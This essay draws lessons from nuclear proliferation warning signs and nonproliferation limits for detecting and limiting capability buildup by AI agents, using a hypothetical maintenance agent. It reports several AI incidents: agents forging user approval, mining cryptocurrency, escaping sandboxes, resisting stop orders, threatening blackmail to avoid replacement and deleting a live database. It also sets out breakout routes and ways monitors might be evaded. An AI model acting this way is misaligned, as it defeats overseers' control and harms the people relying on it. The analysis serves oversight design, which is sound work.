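Political scientists have also looked for measurable traits that predict which countries will seek nuclear weapons, such as wealth, rivalries and type of government. *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies* (Solingen and Malnight, 2023) describes a 2016 study in which Mark Bell tested 31 of these traits. One of his methods was cross-validation, which fits a model to some cases and then checks whether it can predict others. The models predicted little more than an extremely simple model could, and no trait consistently explained or predicted proliferation.

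A bad measure can hide a real cause, so Bell didn't conclude that the variables have no effect. Solingen and Malnight use trade as an example. They argue that governments that want to join the world economy tend to give up nuclear weapons, but researchers often measure that desire by how much a country already trades. South Korea's president adopted an outward-looking policy in 1964, when the country still traded very little.

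The causes of nuclear proliferation may also have changed over time. In *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*, Kaplow (2024) found such a shift by building models from one period and testing them on others.

Human experts have done somewhat better. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would openly become nuclear powers, but not at predicting border changes. The samples were small and the forecasters had little time, but the result suggests that specialists know useful things about particular countries that the standard variables leave out.

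### Technical capacity and nuclear energy

Technical capacity is the most obvious warning sign, and it is useful for ruling countries out, but it is a poor reason to accuse a country of seeking nuclear weapons. In Miller's 2017 study of 1954 to 2000, a basic level of steel and electricity production raised the odds that a country would start a weapons programme about sevenfold. But the average chance of a start was only about 0.24 percent a year, so even a sevenfold increase leaves it below 2 percent. West Germany and Japan had the industry to build a bomb, and US analysts in the 1950s wrongly expected both to seek one.

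A civilian nuclear energy programme is an even weaker warning sign. Miller lists 28 countries that had one and never pursued weapons. Of the 17 that did pursue weapons after 1954, only five had begun an energy programme first, and only Argentina had a working power reactor when it began pursuing weapons. The likelihood ratio is about 2.1 for having a power reactor running or under construction, but 0.7 for a running reactor alone, which would make a running reactor a slightly reassuring sign. Once Miller allowed for a country's wealth and industry, energy programmes had no clear effect.

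Miller argues that nuclear energy programmes attract attention and make a country easier to punish. States seeking weapons faced US sanctions in 29 percent of years if they had an energy programme, and in 9 percent if they didn't. Sweden had hoped to get plutonium for weapons from its power reactors, but by the early 1960s it relied on heavy water from the United States, and the cheaper alternative was a reactor that needed American fuel under American safeguards.

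Attention to nuclear energy programmes can leave other routes to a bomb unwatched. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought that getting a bomb would depend on buying a foreign reactor, but Iraq took a different route. In the 60 assessments that Miller reused, the United States underestimated weapons programmes 52 percent of the time in countries without energy programmes and 15 percent of the time in countries with them. It overestimated them 15 percent of the time in the first group and 48 percent in the second. Analysts were right only about a third of the time in both groups, so knowing that a country had an energy programme mostly changed the kind of mistake they made.

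### Imports

Purchases abroad have exposed some secret nuclear programmes. A.Q. Khan, who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, also ran a network that sold nuclear technology to other states. Intelligence about that network revealed Libya's programme, which Bollfrass describes as "mail-order". US and British agencies had also watched Khan buying parts for Pakistan from early on, but according to Bollfrass they underestimated Pakistan's progress. More generally, Bollfrass found that estimates were less accurate for programmes that imported a lot.

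One possible reason is that buying a part is much easier than making it work. Montgomery argues that secretly supplied parts tend to be very poor, and that Libya and Iraq both failed despite a lot of foreign help. But relying on this argument can lead analysts to underestimate a programme. In 2010 Montgomery thought it doubtful that North Korea had a developed enrichment programme, even though Pakistan appeared to have passed it centrifuge technology. That November, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall that it said held 2,000 centrifuges.

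Iraq's aluminium tubes are the best-known false alarm. In 2001 US intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength tubes, and a shipment was intercepted in Jordan. The CIA judged that they were for centrifuges, and the US government made them a main part of its case that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. But specialists at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and well suited to artillery rockets that Iraq already made. The IAEA reached a similar view shortly before the invasion in March 2003. Investigators later found that Iraq had not revived its programme, and the US Senate's intelligence committee concluded that the tubes were for rockets.

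Iraq would have wanted high-strength tubes for either centrifuges or rockets, so the purchase alone had a likelihood ratio near 1. The useful evidence came from details such as the tubes' dimensions, which favoured rockets.

Imports are therefore a good guide to where to look, but they indicate a buyer's intent only when the item has few other uses. NTI's *Machine Learning Boosts Capacity to Expose Illicit Nuclear Trade, New Study Finds* describes a project that searched millions of trade records and found that automated methods could identify twice as many potentially risky companies as earlier manual work. Even with better searching, someone would still have to find out what those companies were doing.

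### Missing material and refused limits

A large accounting discrepancy is stronger evidence, because a state has few innocent ways to lose bomb material. Sokolski (2018), in *Improving the Role of Intelligence in Counterproliferation Policymaking*, writes that US agencies had good evidence that Israel stole between 100 and 300 pounds of weapons-grade uranium from a plant in Pennsylvania. That is enough for roughly two to five bombs by the IAEA's measure. North Korea's mismatched plutonium samples in 1992 were similarly informative. Such cases are rare, though, and a small theft can be indistinguishable from measurement error.

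The United States did little about the Pennsylvania uranium. Sokolski's project reviewed eight cases with former officials and concluded that a lack of timely intelligence was rarely the reason for inaction. Policymakers often had other priorities, as they did with Israel and Pakistan, or saw no good options. They acted quickly on early signs in South Korea and Taiwan in the late 1970s, when political circumstances favoured action. A company should therefore include in the response time in its warning margin the time managers take to decide whether to acknowledge a warning sign.

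Bollfrass found that analysts learned a lot from formal diplomatic commitments. They looked at which restrictions a government refused, since a refusal can reveal what it wants to keep possible, rather than simply believing promises to stay non-nuclear. Bollfrass also found that intelligence tended to be better where IAEA inspections were stricter, perhaps because inspectors make secret work harder to hide even when they check only declared sites.

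A state's refusal to open a particular site to inspectors is harder to interpret. North Korea had something to hide in 1992, but a state may also refuse because it is protecting an ordinary military secret or hoping for payment. Refusing a lasting limit is probably the better indicator, since a state would lose something by accepting the limit only if it wants the option the limit would remove.

### Public statements

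A government's statement that it wants nuclear weapons is useful evidence, although it may be a bluff. Analysts still need to measure the government's progress. Pakistan and North Korea were both fairly open about wanting nuclear weapons, and Bollfrass notes that US intelligence still underestimated their ability to get them.

Denials are much weaker evidence because almost every government makes them, whether or not it has a weapons programme. Iraq denied having one in the 1980s, when it did, and again in 2002, when it didn't.

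### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In 1998 the press reported that North Korea was digging a huge underground complex at Kumchang-ri, and US officials suspected it was for a secret reactor. The Federation of American Scientists records one claim that the elite engineers, electric wiring and new dam proved the site was nuclear. Quinones, who had worked on North Korea at the State Department, was more cautious in *North Korea's Underground Construction*. He knew from visits that the country put many kinds of facilities underground. He also suggested that intelligence officials had leaked the story to influence policy, and recommended an inspection before anyone drew conclusions.

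The Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Bars U.S. Access to Suspected Nuclear Site* reported that North Korea at first would not allow access to the suspected nuclear site at Geumchang-ri on terms Washington would accept. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, North Korea said the site was for storing food and asked for $300 million to let inspectors in. It later accepted food aid instead.

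In May 1999 a team of 14 Americans spent three days at the site. They measured and filmed the tunnels, most of which were still bare rock, and found no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The State Department's report, printed in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), concluded that the site did not at that time violate North Korea's agreement with the United States. A second team found the site unchanged a year later, according to *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

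The inspectors could show that the tunnels were empty, but not what North Korea had meant to put in them. Critics also pointed out that North Korea could still convert the site. Even so, the original evidence was weak. Any large underground complex needs engineers, power and water, so together these signs were only one piece of evidence. If three independent signs each have a likelihood ratio of 3, together they multiply the odds by 27. If all three appear because someone is building something large, the second and third may add almost nothing to the first.

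Construction is more informative when the structure is distinctive. Miller recounts that the United States spotted a North Korean reactor under construction in 1982 and recognised two years later that it was well suited to making plutonium. But this sign is easy to miss or misread. Sokolski notes that US intelligence overlooked the early construction of Syria's reactor.

### The same signs in an AI agent

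Each of these signs has a rough counterpart in an agent. The last column of the table gives any direct evidence from AI systems.

| Sign in a state | Record | Counterpart in an agent | Evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical capacity | Good for ruling states out, poor on intent | General skill | Direct on what agents can do, but only analogy on whether skill predicts a buildup |
| Energy programme | Weak | Broad access that the job requires | Analogy only |
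| Imports | Good for finding programmes, poor on purpose | Purchases | Analogy only |
| Missing material | Strong when the loss is large | Gaps in the ledger | Analogy, with partial support from ROME's unexplained traffic |
| Refusal of inspections or limits | Fairly strong for lasting limits, mixed for single sites | Resistance to limits | Direct, but mixed |
| Public statements | Admissions useful, denials weak | Stated reasoning | Direct, but mixed |
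| Suspicious construction | Good only if distinctive | Accounts, connections or scripts that no task needs | A few direct cases |

General skill and broad access mainly help in deciding which agents to watch. If Caretaker ran on a model that couldn't carry out a lockout, its engineers could worry less about it. But the parcel company wanted a capable model with administrator access, so Caretaker's skill and access are no evidence that it is preparing anything. If the company watches only its most powerful agents, it will repeat the mistake US analysts made with Iraq and may miss a minor agent that has found another route.

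As with aluminium tubes, engineers should consider how often a well-behaved agent would make the same purchase, as well as whether a dangerous one would. Caretaker buys ordinary servers for its normal work, and they suit nearly any purpose. Renting hundreds of graphics processors would be a stronger warning sign, because a parcel company's server maintenance has little use for them.

Unexplained connections come closest to being a distinctive sign of capability buildup. One example is ROME's link to an outside address, which no task called for. The workaround that a version of Claude Fable 5.1 saved for future outages is more ambiguous. It could be useful for something worse, but its existence doesn't show what it was for.

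Resistance to limits has been a noisy sign so far. In SysAdmin, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 often refused stop orders that could have been fake, yet the reviewers seldom confirmed power-seeking in either model. By analogy with states, a better test would offer the agent a permanent limit that doesn't affect its work. For example, Caretaker's engineers could announce that they will remove its ability to delete backups and that a person will delete them from now on. An agent that aims only to complete its tickets should have little reason to object.

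### Where the comparison could fail

Miller's 2017 nuclear data contain only 15 starts of a weapons programme, four of them in countries with a power reactor running or under construction. The likelihood ratio for having such a reactor is 2.1, but with so few cases it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 4.4. The reactor could therefore be slight evidence against a weapons programme or moderate evidence for one. The 199 assessments from 1957 to 1966 provide less evidence than their number suggests, since many repeat a judgement about the same country.

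States also adapt to being watched. Miller argues that a state which wants to avoid detection is probably better off without an energy programme, because reactors attract inspectors and spies. A warning sign can therefore lose its value once it is widely known that analysts rely on it. An AI agent could adapt too, even without any plan to deceive. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions keeping a spare credential, training might stop the model from mentioning spare credentials without stopping it from keeping them. Signs based on the resources themselves, such as extra servers, are harder to lose this way, because an agent has to obtain the servers before it can use them.

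An AI agent's written reasoning is comparable to a state's public statements, but more doubtful as a warning sign. It should be better evidence in one way, because an agent often uses it to work out what to do next. When Opus wrote that it was trying to raise its pass rate above 70 percent, its actions fitted that explanation. But written reasoning may leave out what matters. Mythos 5.1 could recognise a test without mentioning it, and GPT-6 Astra can probably do some fairly long tasks without writing any reasoning. As with states, an admission deserves attention, but an innocent explanation is only weak evidence of innocence.

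Researchers can run an AI agent repeatedly, which gives them a large advantage over people who study states and cannot rerun the Cold War to find out how often harmless countries dig tunnels. Caretaker's engineers could run 1,000 ordinary copies in a staged network and another 1,000 with secret instructions to prepare a lockout, then count how often each warning sign appears in each group. If 60 percent of the instructed copies and 3 percent of the ordinary ones kept a spare credential, that sign would have a likelihood ratio of 20.

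That figure would apply only to agents that hoard because someone told them to. An agent that developed the tendency during training might hoard differently, and might behave well in the staged network. The 3 percent figure would be more reliable, because ordinary copies are easy to obtain and resemble the agent at work. The engineers could at least learn which signs are common in harmless agents. US analysts failed to do this before they accused Belgium and Canada of wanting nuclear weapons.

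## Limiting what agents can accumulate

Even a good warning sign leaves an overseer unsure what an agent intends. Limits on accumulation partly avoid this problem because they apply to harmless and harmful agents alike. Nuclear diplomats have tried four kinds: caps on how much nuclear material a state may hold, limits on how long the state may hold it, guaranteed supplies that make holding it unnecessary, and responses agreed in advance. Each has a counterpart for AI agents, and overseers can compare them using the warning margin.

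### Caps on stock

The JCPOA capped the machines Iran could run and the uranium it could keep. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021), Iran could install 6,104 first-generation centrifuges and enrich uranium with 5,060 of them for ten years. It couldn't enrich above 3.67 percent or keep more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. The deal also limited which advanced centrifuges Iran could test, and how many.

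By Heinonen's figures, 5,060 machines each producing up to 1 separative work unit (SWU) a year would need about a year to make one bomb's worth from natural uranium, which roughly matches the official breakout estimate of 12 months. The cap on uranium removed most of the head start Iran's enriched stock had given it. The permitted 300 kilograms contained at most 11 kilograms of uranium-235, less than half a significant quantity.

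Caps also make violations easier to detect, because inspectors only have to compare a number with a limit, not judge what the excess is for. Iran's breach in July 2019 was unmistakable even though it enriched uranium only slightly above the cap. It would still have needed at least a year to make enough material for a weapon, according to The Iran Primer, a reference site from the US Institute of Peace. But a cap lasts only as long as the state respects it. By November 2024 Iran could have made that much material in a week or less, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

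For an AI agent, the equivalent is a quota on compute, spending or running copies. A company can work out the quota from the warning margin. Caretaker's fastest route to a lockout has 6 hours of waiting and sequential work plus 240 hours of testing that copies can share, while detection and response take 28 hours. The margin is positive only if

6 + 240/*n* > 28

which means fewer than 11 copies. With a quota of 10, the breakout time would be 30 hours instead of the 10 hours that the payment credential made possible. Caretaker normally needs no more than four copies, so this quota would cost the company almost nothing.

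A tight quota on servers would be more disruptive. In the busy month when Caretaker rented six extra servers, such a quota would have delayed updates, some of which fix security holes. The company could raise the quota for a particular ticket and lower it again afterward.

There is little direct evidence on how well quotas restrain agents, but several incidents suggest how they could fail. A rule requiring user approval failed when Claude Fable 5.1 forged the approval to free up computing power, because the rule relied on the model to report approval honestly. ROME mined cryptocurrency on processors its developers were already paying for, so a spending cap might not have stopped it.

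A quota also covers only the accounts a company controls. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI agents had escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described "self-sovereign" agents that could earn money and buy their own computing power. Only the owners of the hardware could impose a quota on such an agent. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that governments track high-end AI chips by monitoring shipments, checking inventories and building location checks into the chips.

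### Limits on duration

Russia supplies the fuel for Iran's Bushehr reactor and has agreed to take the used fuel back. Used fuel contains plutonium, so this arrangement limits how long Iran keeps material it could reprocess for a bomb, without stopping Iran from running the reactor.

A credential that expires when its ticket closes works the same way. If Caretaker's payment credential had expired once Caretaker renewed the software licence, the agent would have gone back to four copies and a breakout time of 66 hours. Anything it had rented with the credential would have had to expire too, or it could have rented 60 servers in the first hour and kept them.

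Expiry also forces an agent to request access again if it wants to keep it, much as the Volt Typhoon hackers had to return for new passwords. Suppose a credential lasts one day and an engineer questions 1 percent of renewals. An agent that kept its access for 90 days would need 89 renewals, and the chance of an engineer questioning at least one would be 1 − 0.99⁸⁹, or about 59 percent. This assumes that engineers judge each request independently. If they habitually approve everything, the chance could be close to zero.

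Short-lived credentials are already ordinary technology. Amazon's cloud service can issue ones that last 15 minutes. The main drawback is that they can interrupt work, for example when a credential expires halfway through a long backup.

Environments can expire as well. If the company wiped Caretaker's working files every night, four copies could not finish the 60 hours of testing they would need for a lockout before the files were deleted. Sixty copies could finish in four hours, so the reset works much better alongside a quota. The reset also has to cover every place where an agent can save something for later. The near-final version of Fable 5.1 saved a workaround for future outages, and a reset would have removed it only if it covered that file.

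Resets also erase useful memory. Caretaker would lose its records of which disk was unreliable and how it fixed a recurring fault last month. The company could keep approved notes and delete everything else, but someone would have to read the notes to approve them.

### Removing the need to hold

Some states want their own enrichment plants because they fear losing access to fuel. A reliable outside supply removes that reason. The IAEA owns a bank of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. The bank received its full stock of 90 tonnes in late 2019, and the IAEA says this is typically enough for one full load of a large reactor or three of its periodic refuellings. Donors contributed $150 million, which the IAEA expects to cover 20 years of operation.

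The IAEA says a state can draw on the bank only if exceptional circumstances have disrupted the fuel supply to a power plant and the state can't get fuel any other way. The state must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement and be complying with it. Russia keeps another guaranteed reserve at Angarsk, according to the nuclear news agency NucNet.

The IAEA notes that these reserves are small and that a state can use the bank without giving up the right to build its own fuel plants. That makes the bank easier to accept but limits what it can achieve. The bank could still make a new enrichment plant a stronger warning sign, since a state with guaranteed fuel has one less innocent reason to build one.

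A company can go further with an AI agent and have a service, called a broker, perform sensitive actions on the agent's behalf. To delete an old backup, Caretaker would send a request to the broker, which would check that a ticket calls for the deletion and that a newer backup exists, then delete the file using its own credential. Caretaker couldn't copy the credential because it would never see it, which solves one of the worst problems with accounting for passwords.

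The broker can also impose a delay. If the company has 400 backups and the broker deletes at most five a day, destroying them all would take about 80 days, however many copies of itself Caretaker runs.

In October 2025, Anthropic released a web version of its coding agent, Claude Code, that uses a broker. The agent works in a sandbox that doesn't contain the user's credentials for GitHub, a service that stores code. The broker, a separate program outside the sandbox, holds the credentials and checks, for example, that the agent is changing only the permitted branch. Anthropic also reported that sandboxing had cut permission requests to its own staff by 84 percent, so a well-designed limit can also save work.

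Telling an agent not to use a credential is a poor substitute for taking the credential away. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database even though the customer had told it to make no changes. Replit responded by separating the databases that agents use for development from live ones.

A broker holds every dangerous credential, so it becomes the most valuable target on the network. Someone also has to write its rules, and rules that block strange requests will sometimes block legitimate ones in an emergency. Caretaker could still get a harmful action through the broker if the rules allow it, so engineers should count what an agent can make the broker do as part of that agent's reach.

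### Responses agreed in advance

The JCPOA's snapback process let any remaining participant trigger the return of earlier UN sanctions. The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Iran's allies couldn't block them with a veto. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month.

Agreements like this shorten the time it takes to respond. With a hidden violation and a response that took a year, the warning margin under the JCPOA was about −3 months. A one-month response would have made it about +8 months. But sanctions don't physically stop centrifuges, so a faster response helps only if they persuade the state to stop in time.

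A company can make its response to an agent almost immediate. For example, software could freeze Caretaker's account whenever the agent tries to start more than ten copies. The freeze should cut off access rather than ask the agent to stop, since two of the models in SysAdmin often disputed stop orders.

Automatic responses turn false alarms into lost work. If Caretaker's engineers had six false alarms a year and needed four hours to clear each one, they would lose 24 hours a year. A provider with 4,000 false alarms a day couldn't suspend an agent for each one. It could first freeze new purchases, then revoke credentials, and stop the agent only if the evidence got stronger.

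The table compares the limits for Caretaker, assuming that each one works as intended.

| Limit | Breakout | Detection | Response | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 24 hours | 4 hours | −18 hours |
| Quota of 10 copies | 30 hours | 24 hours | 4 hours | +2 hours |
| Payment credential that expires with its ticket | 66 hours | 24 hours | 4 hours | +38 hours |
| Broker that deletes five backups a day | 80 days | 24 hours | 4 hours | About +79 days |
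| Automatic freeze | 10 hours | Minutes | Minutes | Nearly +10 hours |

The broker does best because it controls a step this route requires. If Caretaker found another way to destroy the backups, such as overwriting the disks, most of the 79 days would disappear.

OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a training sandbox. The company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). A company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, so it has a reason to set its triggers for pausing too high unless its rivals accept the same ones.

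### What latency does for its holder

These limits are more urgent if latent capability has effects before anyone uses it. Scholars of nuclear latency disagree about whether it does. Tristan Volpe argues in *Leveraging Latency* (2023) that a state can win concessions by threatening to build a bomb, but only at an intermediate level of capability. With too little, the threat isn't believable, and with too much, the state can't convincingly promise to stop.

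Iran bargained this way in 2019. As it exceeded the JCPOA's caps, its foreign minister, Javad Zarif, wrote that the steps were "reversible only through E3 compliance", meaning compliance by Britain, France and Germany.

Fuhrmann and Tkach found that states with enrichment or reprocessing plants were less likely to become targets in military disputes. In *Influence Without Arms* (2024), Fuhrmann argues that nuclear latency can deter enemies and increase a state's influence, but can also set off arms races and preventive attacks. Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark, in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), also weigh the advantages of latency against the suspicion and pressure it attracts.

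An actor has to bargain to gain leverage or deter others. It has to want something, let others know what it could do, and persuade them that it will hold back if they cooperate. Caretaker's spare credentials give it no leverage if nobody knows about them and it makes no demands.

In tests Anthropic published in 2025, models from several developers threatened to expose a fictional executive's affair to avoid being replaced. Some models did so in up to 96 percent of runs. The scenario was designed to leave the models few other options, but the results show that a model can use something it holds, in this case information, as leverage.

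Other effects don't depend on bargaining. A thief can steal an agent's credentials, and a confused agent can delete the wrong backups. Fear can also cause instability even if the agent has no plans, because its overseers or its owner's rivals may act on what it could do. The companies and governments that own AI systems do bargain, so Volpe's argument may apply to them better than to their agents.

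### Acting on capability alone

Preventive action means stopping an actor because of what it could do, without evidence that it intends to do it. One objection is that it punishes the innocent. Based on Fuhrmann and Tkach's data, a policy of attacking every country with an enrichment or reprocessing plant would have been wrong about two-thirds of the time.

It can also backfire. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq spent the following decade on the secret enrichment programme that inspectors discovered in 1991. Historians disagree about how much the attack caused this, but it didn't end Iraq's nuclear ambitions and may have led Iraq to hide them better.

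Whether the objection applies to agents depends on the cost of being wrong. Suppose *p* is the chance that a buildup would lead to harm, *H* is the cost of the harm and *C* is the cost of acting against a harmless actor. If acting reliably prevents the harm, it is worthwhile when

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*)

Revoking a spare credential might waste $200 of an engineer's time, while a lockout might cost $2 million. With those figures, the company should revoke the credential if the chance of harm is above 1 in 10,000. It doesn't need to accuse Caretaker of anything, and it can restore the credential if a ticket requires it. When the action is bombing a reactor, *C* includes deaths and possibly a war, so by the same reasoning, the evidence must be much stronger.

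Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one country made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, using anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and compare it to nuclear deterrence. To keep this deterrence stable, they recommend clear escalation ladders, more transparency about data centres, and building them far from cities.

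The threat of sabotage might discourage a reckless project, but states would have to judge each other's intentions from their capabilities, which nuclear analysts have often done badly. From outside, a data centre used to train a medical model may look much like one used to train a weapon. A government that expects an attack also has a reason to hide its work or finish it sooner. Limits on agents that are easy to apply and reverse avoid most of these problems, and the argument for them doesn't justify sabotage.

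### Rules for models and rules for agents

Few current rules limit what a running agent may hold. Most concern what a model can do, and the main example is developers' safety frameworks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a company uses these to specify in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make biological weapons. A test result then triggers the company's response. Sixteen companies signed commitments of this kind at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, points out that such commitments rely on accurate tests, and that some of the best tests are now too easy for the newest models.

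The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories define levels of risk and decide beforehand which are acceptable. They must consider loss of control, and they count access to tools and computing power among the sources of risk. The code comes closer to covering what agents hold, but it sets no specific limit on it.

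The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, includes something like a rule on access. Under the accord, companies should ensure that their models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways, and should have internal controls on the models' capabilities and alignment. An internal team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee should check the controls. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

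Each company has since agreed to form a safety team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. But *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The White House wants to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

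"Unexpected" access is hard to audit. A rule that no agent may keep a credential after its ticket closes is easier to check, because an auditor needs only a list of credentials and a list of tickets. Rost rates voluntary commitments by leading AI companies as the weakest design of the six arrangements compared, but also calls them the operative rules for the most capable systems. Adding specific limits on what agents may hold would be a fairly easy way to strengthen these commitments.

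### Capping models by perplexity

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

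The suggested measure is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist set out a week earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that much of modern AI harnesses the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text. Perplexity measures how well it does so:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Developers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

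Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most basic is that loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and misses the reinforcement learning that follows. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit based on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

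Kaplan also argues that the measure is easy to game, because a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but might miss subtler ones, such as changing how the model splits up text.

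Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which may make misaligned behaviour more likely. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

It is uncertain how much a cap would slow progress. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved enormously. They have improved a lot since then. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that publicly released models with the same perplexity still improved 52 percent as fast as the best such models, with a range of 35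 to 75 percent. If the result holds for the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

Larsen and colleagues add that companies could keep discovering better training methods without using them. If the cap ended, or one company broke it, the stored discoveries would allow rapid catch-up. These discoveries are another form of latent capability and resemble the enriched uranium that made Iran's breakout time so short. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance, and would favour it more if it also limited unused progress. That seems fair, since auditors can improve a flawed measure once companies have agreed to be audited.

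For a company like Caretaker's, a cap would mainly keep its estimates of skill accurate for longer. If growth in time horizons slowed to 52 percent of its present pace, they would double about every 250 days instead of every 129. Ivanov measured a different index, so this is only a rough guide. The cap would do nothing about a payment credential with no spending limit.
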